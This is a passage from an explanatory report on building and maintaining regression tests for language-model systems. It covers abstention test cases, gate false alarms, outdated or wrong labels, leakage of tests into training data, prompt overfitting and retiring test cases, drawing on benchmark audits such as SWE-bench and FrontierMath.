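| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Each time the average improved, some groups did worse, but the counts of worse groups probably overstate the harm. Muse and colleagues count a group as worse if it has even one more failure than before, and they apparently compared one run of each version. They also chose groups with consistent results on the old version, and a group that passed every task can only stay the same or decline. Suppose a group has eight tasks, each with a true success rate of 95 percent, and all eight passed on the first run. Rerunning the unchanged system would produce at least one failure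 34 percent of the time.

CASPER's other purpose is to save computing time. It runs one to four tasks from each group on the new version and predicts which groups have got worse, so that developers can test those first. It did 8 to 49 percent better than random order on a measure of how early the worsened groups appear in the list. This helps when each test is a long repair job, but five runs of 50 invoice fixtures take only 250 replies, so a company can usually run them all.

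The argument for groups is strongest where occasional errors are normal, as with toxic comments. It is weaker for the damaged invoice, where the correct outcome is certain and one guess can cause a wrong payment. Song's method requires every case to pass for abstention rules, but only a pass rate such as 95 percent within each group for rules about ordinary quality. If a judge can't reach a verdict, Song counts this as a failure under an abstention rule but leaves it out of the quality score. For the invoices, a company could require every ambiguous case to pass and allow two failures among 40 twins, since an avoidable abstention usually wastes only a clerk's time.

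### Do gates catch faults planted on purpose?

A tester can check a gate by giving it a version with a known fault. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, did this with a system that sorts support tickets, using GPT-4.1 and 60 tickets from each of two collections. One faulty prompt shifted how the system sorted tickets, and the other lacked important safety rules. The gate compared each with the normal prompt and blocked both faulty prompts on both collections.

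| Tickets and prompt | Tickets sorted correctly | Tickets that met the policy rules |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support, normal | 28.3% | 96.7% |
| Customer support, shifted sorting | 35.0% | 88.3% |
| Customer support, no safety rules | 35.0% | 0% |
| IT, normal | 38.3% | 93.3% |
| IT, shifted sorting | 37.3% | 91.5% |
| IT, no safety rules | 40.0% | 0% |

Without the safety rules, the system sorted slightly more tickets correctly in both collections but broke the policy on every ticket. A gate based only on sorting accuracy would have passed both versions.

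The results are weaker evidence about subtle faults. A fall to zero is easy to detect, but the IT version with shifted sorting differed from the normal one by only one or two tickets on each measure. With the normal prompt, policy compliance on three larger samples of IT tickets ranged from 94.0 to 96.5 percent, so a two-point difference could easily be chance. Maiorano doesn't report sending the unchanged version through the gate again. Without that control, the experiment can't show how often the gate raises a false alarm, and a gate that blocked everything would also have scored four out of four.

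Song includes such controls in a much smaller test, which involves no language model. A program must divide electricity demand between two data centres. The faulty version treats a missing capacity record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts that may not exist. The test catches this error and correctly accepts the same shortage when the recorded capacity is zero. Because the program always gives the same output, the test provides no evidence about gates for varying replies.

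A company can test its own gate by adding faults at a known rate. It can first run the current version through the gate 20 times and count the false alarms. It can then make a copy in which a program replaces one in five replies about the damaged invoice, chosen at random, with "1,200 euros". If the model otherwise abstains reliably, a five-run gate should block this copy about two times in three. If the gate blocks it much less often, the problem is probably in the gate's own software, such as a judge that accepts the guess or a script that retries failed runs without reporting them.

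## How long does a permanent test case stay valid?

A test case stays valid as long as its label is correct and passing it still helps predict how the system will handle real documents. The damaged invoice could meet both conditions for decades, but a case that depends on a company rule may become invalid the day the rule changes.

### Why keep a case after fixing the fault?

Suppose a model guesses the total on the damaged invoice in March, a developer corrects the prompt, and the case passes in April. Any later change to the model or prompt could make the model guess again, and it's hard to predict which cases a change will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and in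 each of five updates the new version failed 10 to 17 of those. The old model's low confidence didn't fully explain which problems the new version failed. Comparing the two models' probabilities helped on some tasks, but no signal worked best on every task, so a company that kept only the cases it expected to break would miss some.

Returning to the old version of a model can also break cases. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models as judges of search results and found that undoing a successful upgrade can lose more correct judgements than the upgrade did. For example, if an upgrade fixes 20 cases and breaks 5, undoing it breaks the 20 and fixes the 5. Step-by-step rubric prompts also lost more correct judgements than a simpler prompt in nearly all model families. Testers who use such a rubric to score abstention should therefore revalidate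 the judge after every update.

Song proposes keeping test cases permanently, with a formal review required to change or remove an obsolete one. When the system fails in use, experts remove the private details and write a case that reproduces the failure. Once developers have merged the fix, the case joins the permanent set used to decide releases. Nobody may drop a failing case to get a release through. This ban is sensible, because a developer under pressure to release may also be able to delete the test.

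Song has no controlled evidence that this rule prevents faults, and calls a controlled study the most important next step.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes keeping carefully cleaned public benchmarks in use until models make no mistakes on them. Researchers tend to drop a benchmark once scores level off at around 90 to 95 percent and to blame the remaining errors on bad labels, so developers have little reason to fix the last real failures.

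A test set that only grows will also block more releases by chance. If a model passes each run 99.9 percent of the time and each case is run five times, its chance of passing every run falls from 78 percent with 50 cases to 37 percent with 200 and 8 percent with 500. As the set grows, the company has more need to retest failures before blaming the new version.

### When the rule or the facts change

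The test case about Nora gives only her income, which isn't enough to tell whether she qualifies for the heating grant. If the council drops the requirement that applicants have a child, her income alone makes her eligible. The test's expected answer is still to abstain, so a model that applies the new rule fails and one that applies the old rule passes.

The remedy is to give each label a version and a reason.

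| Label version | Rule in force | Correct outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low income and a young child, or disability benefit | Conditional answer, question or abstention | The child and the benefit are both unknown |
| 2 | Low income, or disability benefit | Eligible | The stated income is enough |

In Song's method, the tester updates the test cases after the written rule changes. A retired rule keeps its identifier and its replacement gets a new one, so the tester can find every case that depends on the old rule. After relabelling those cases, the tester reruns both the old and new versions of the system, because otherwise a change in the score might come from the new labels rather than from the system. A case that quotes its rule in the prompt doesn't need relabelling, because it only tests what the quoted rule implies, but it may end up testing a rule that nobody uses.

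Labels that depend on facts about the world also go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), Jiang, Chang and colleagues checked five sets of factual questions released between 2017 and 2023. Among questions whose answers change over time, 24 to 64 percent of the stored answers differed from what an automatic search found in July 2025. One set still listed China as the most populous country, although India now is. Across eight models, the model gave an up-to-date answer that was marked wrong because the stored answer was old on 8 to 24 percent of these questions.

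The true share of outdated answers may be lower than reported. In a checked sample, the search tool's answers matched its evidence only about 90 percent of the time. The 64 percent figure also comes from yes-or-no questions, so it would mean that most of the answers had reversed.

When Jiang and colleagues gave models the passages that came with one set of these questions, the models tended to repeat the passages' outdated answers. That would be correct for the invoices, because the question there is what the file shows.

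A label that requires abstention can become wrong when someone finds the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on open problems collected from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and people or AI systems have since solved 17 of them. The same could happen to the questions in AbstentionBench that nobody can answer yet. Labels could also become wrong when a document collection grows. In the research assistant Munin, a program that follows references expanded the collection from 3,922 uploaded papers to 68,500. A question that had no answer in the smaller collection might well have one in the larger.

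### When a better reader arrives

Suppose two annotators agree that a blurred digit is unreadable, and a model released three years later correctly reads it as a 3. Under the stored label, any single answer counts as a failure, so the regression test blocks the better model.

A tester who made the blur knows the true digits, so they can check whether a new model can read them. If 30 blurred cases each hide one random digit, a model that guesses will get about three right. If a new model gets 12 right, luck is an unlikely explanation, and at least some of the digits are readable. The tester should then relabel those cases as answerable.

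Removing the information entirely is safer for a permanent case. The tester can make ten copies of the page, one for each possible digit, apply the same damage to all ten and compare the files. If the files are identical, no future model can work out the digit from the page. A solid grey box usually passes this check, but a blur usually fails because it leaves faint differences. The comparison also reveals less obvious clues, such as a narrow 1 that shifts the next digit to the left. Real scans rarely contain solid grey boxes, so the set still needs some blurred pages, each with a date for checking the label again.

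Fischer and colleagues similarly removed information by deleting source papers from Munin's collection. With two of the three models, the system then abstained on about nine in ten questions it had previously answered correctly, and with the third it abstained on about eight in ten.

### When a case leaks into training data

Models are trained on public text, which can include the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated a popular set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. It used GPT-5 to prompt three other models over 15 turns and test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identifier.

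Leaked test cases can make a model's abstention score too high or too low. A model that has memorised the expected response to the damaged invoice may abstain there but guess on the next stained page. A model that has memorised the undamaged version may report 1,200 euros on the damaged copy, which is a failure even though the amount is right. The second problem is a particular risk for tests made by deleting facts from well-known public questions.

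OpenAI recommends writing test cases privately, password-protecting any that are published, and adding *canary strings*, unique text that lets developers find and remove the cases from training data. A company's own invoices may never appear online, but each test run can send them to the model's provider, so the company should check whether the provider is allowed to train on them.

Fresh variants also help protect against leaked test cases. The program that made the damaged invoice can make another with a new supplier, layout and total, and the correct label is known because the damage is created in the same way. If a model passes the originals much more often than equally difficult variants, it has probably learned the originals. RefusalBench has a similar system for text, with six kinds of flaw at three levels of severity, and Fischer and colleagues provide their test suite for other laboratories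 to run on their own papers. Neither example shows how reliably fresh variants reveal a leak.

### When developers tune the prompt to the test

Developers can also overfit a prompt to the test cases they can see. After the model fails the damaged invoice case, someone may add the line "If a stain hides a digit in the total, say so." The model then passes that case but still guesses when the footnote for an asterisk is missing.

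Song's remedy is a protected set of test cases that developers can't read. If someone has to inspect a protected case to find a fault, that case moves to the ordinary set and a new one takes its place. A case made from a real failure can't go into the protected set, because developers saw it while writing the fix.

The gap in pass rates between the two sets gives a rough measure of tuning. If a model passes 48 of 50 visible cases but only 40 of 50 protected ones, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult, for example because the tester assigned cases to them at random.

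Even a hidden set becomes less valid if developers use its score to choose between prompts. Suppose they test 20 prompts on 50 hidden cases, and each prompt has a true pass rate of 80 percent. If the results are independent, the best prompt would score about 90 percent by luck. The company should therefore use the hidden set for release decisions and choose prompts with other cases.

Fischer and colleagues use a small version of this separation. Munin must pass 18 handwritten cases before a change goes live, and a program checks that none of them appears among the 244 examples that help route questions inside the system. The program looks only for exact matches, so it would miss a lightly reworded copy. Like Song, Fischer and colleagues don't test whether the separation reduces faults in use.

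### When the set fills with old failures

Suppose a company adds 40 test cases a year, mostly from stained paper invoices. After five years it has 200, but nine in ten invoices now arrive as electronic files, and the most common fault is a merged column. The model could pass 198 of the 200 cases and still guess on most of the faulty invoices the company now receives.

The old cases can still catch old faults, but their pass rate no longer shows how well the system performs now. The random sample used to check calibration can measure current performance if the company draws and labels a new one regularly, perhaps every quarter. Zhou recommends keeping a frozen set of past failures and adding new cases from regular attempts to make the system fail, because fixed sets become outdated as models and their uses change.

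### Labels that were wrong from the start

A label can be wrong from the start, and freezing the test case preserves the mistake. In its SWE-bench audit, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, although three experts had vetted every problem when OpenAI assembled the set in 2024. The tests for one problem required a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution with a different name would fail.

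OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems and chose them because a model had struggled with them, so the share of flawed problems is probably lower in the whole set than in the audited group. The flawed problems it found make up about 16 percent of the 500, and the 362 it didn't audit may contain more.

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, also needed extensive corrections. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, also from Epoch AI, reports that the next month, after a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent of the collection.

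These error rates don't apply to abstention cases. Checking a FrontierMath answer can take an expert hours or days, but a clerk can confirm in a minute that two different totals fit a stained page. FrontierMath also gives credit only for the correct answer, while an abstention case accepts several outcomes.

The missing function name is closer to an abstention problem. The description allowed many names but the test accepted only one, so a model that asked which name to use would have failed. A tester would make a similar mistake by labelling the damaged invoice "1,200 euros".

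Replacing a flawed set with a newer one may not help. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

The second audit tested a procedure for relabelling. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the software's analysis. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. The two reviews agreed on the kind of flaw in 74 percent of cases. AI can therefore help find bad labels, but the agent-assisted review missed problems that the engineers noticed, and neither review covered tasks the software had not flagged.

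A company with 200 fixtures could have two people relabel 50 of them each quarter, so that every case is rechecked once a year. They should write down their own label for each case before they see the stored label or any model's response. The sample must include cases that the model passes. Checking only failures would find labels that cause good responses to fail, but would miss labels that allow bad responses to pass, such as one that allows "The total appears to be 1,200 euros, but please verify" on the damaged invoice.

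### Retiring a case

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists reasons to retire a public benchmark, including leaked answers, tasks that no longer matter, outdated assumptions, labels whose meaning has shifted, and scores so high that the test can't separate good models from better ones. The last reason doesn't apply to a regression test, which the company expects every model version to pass.

It helps to write the rule for retiring test cases before anyone needs it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that problems leave its collection of unsolved problems, which is separate from the main FrontierMath set, once an AI or a person solves them. When Epoch corrected the main set, it kept the old version available and published how many problems it had changed or removed. A company can similarly archive each retired case with the date, the reason and the name of the person who approved the retirement.

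A failing case needs the most careful review, because either the model or the label could be wrong. Someone who isn't responsible for the release should relabel it without seeing the model's response. If the label is right, the release has to wait. If the label is wrong, the tester corrects it and reruns the case on the old and new versions of the model.
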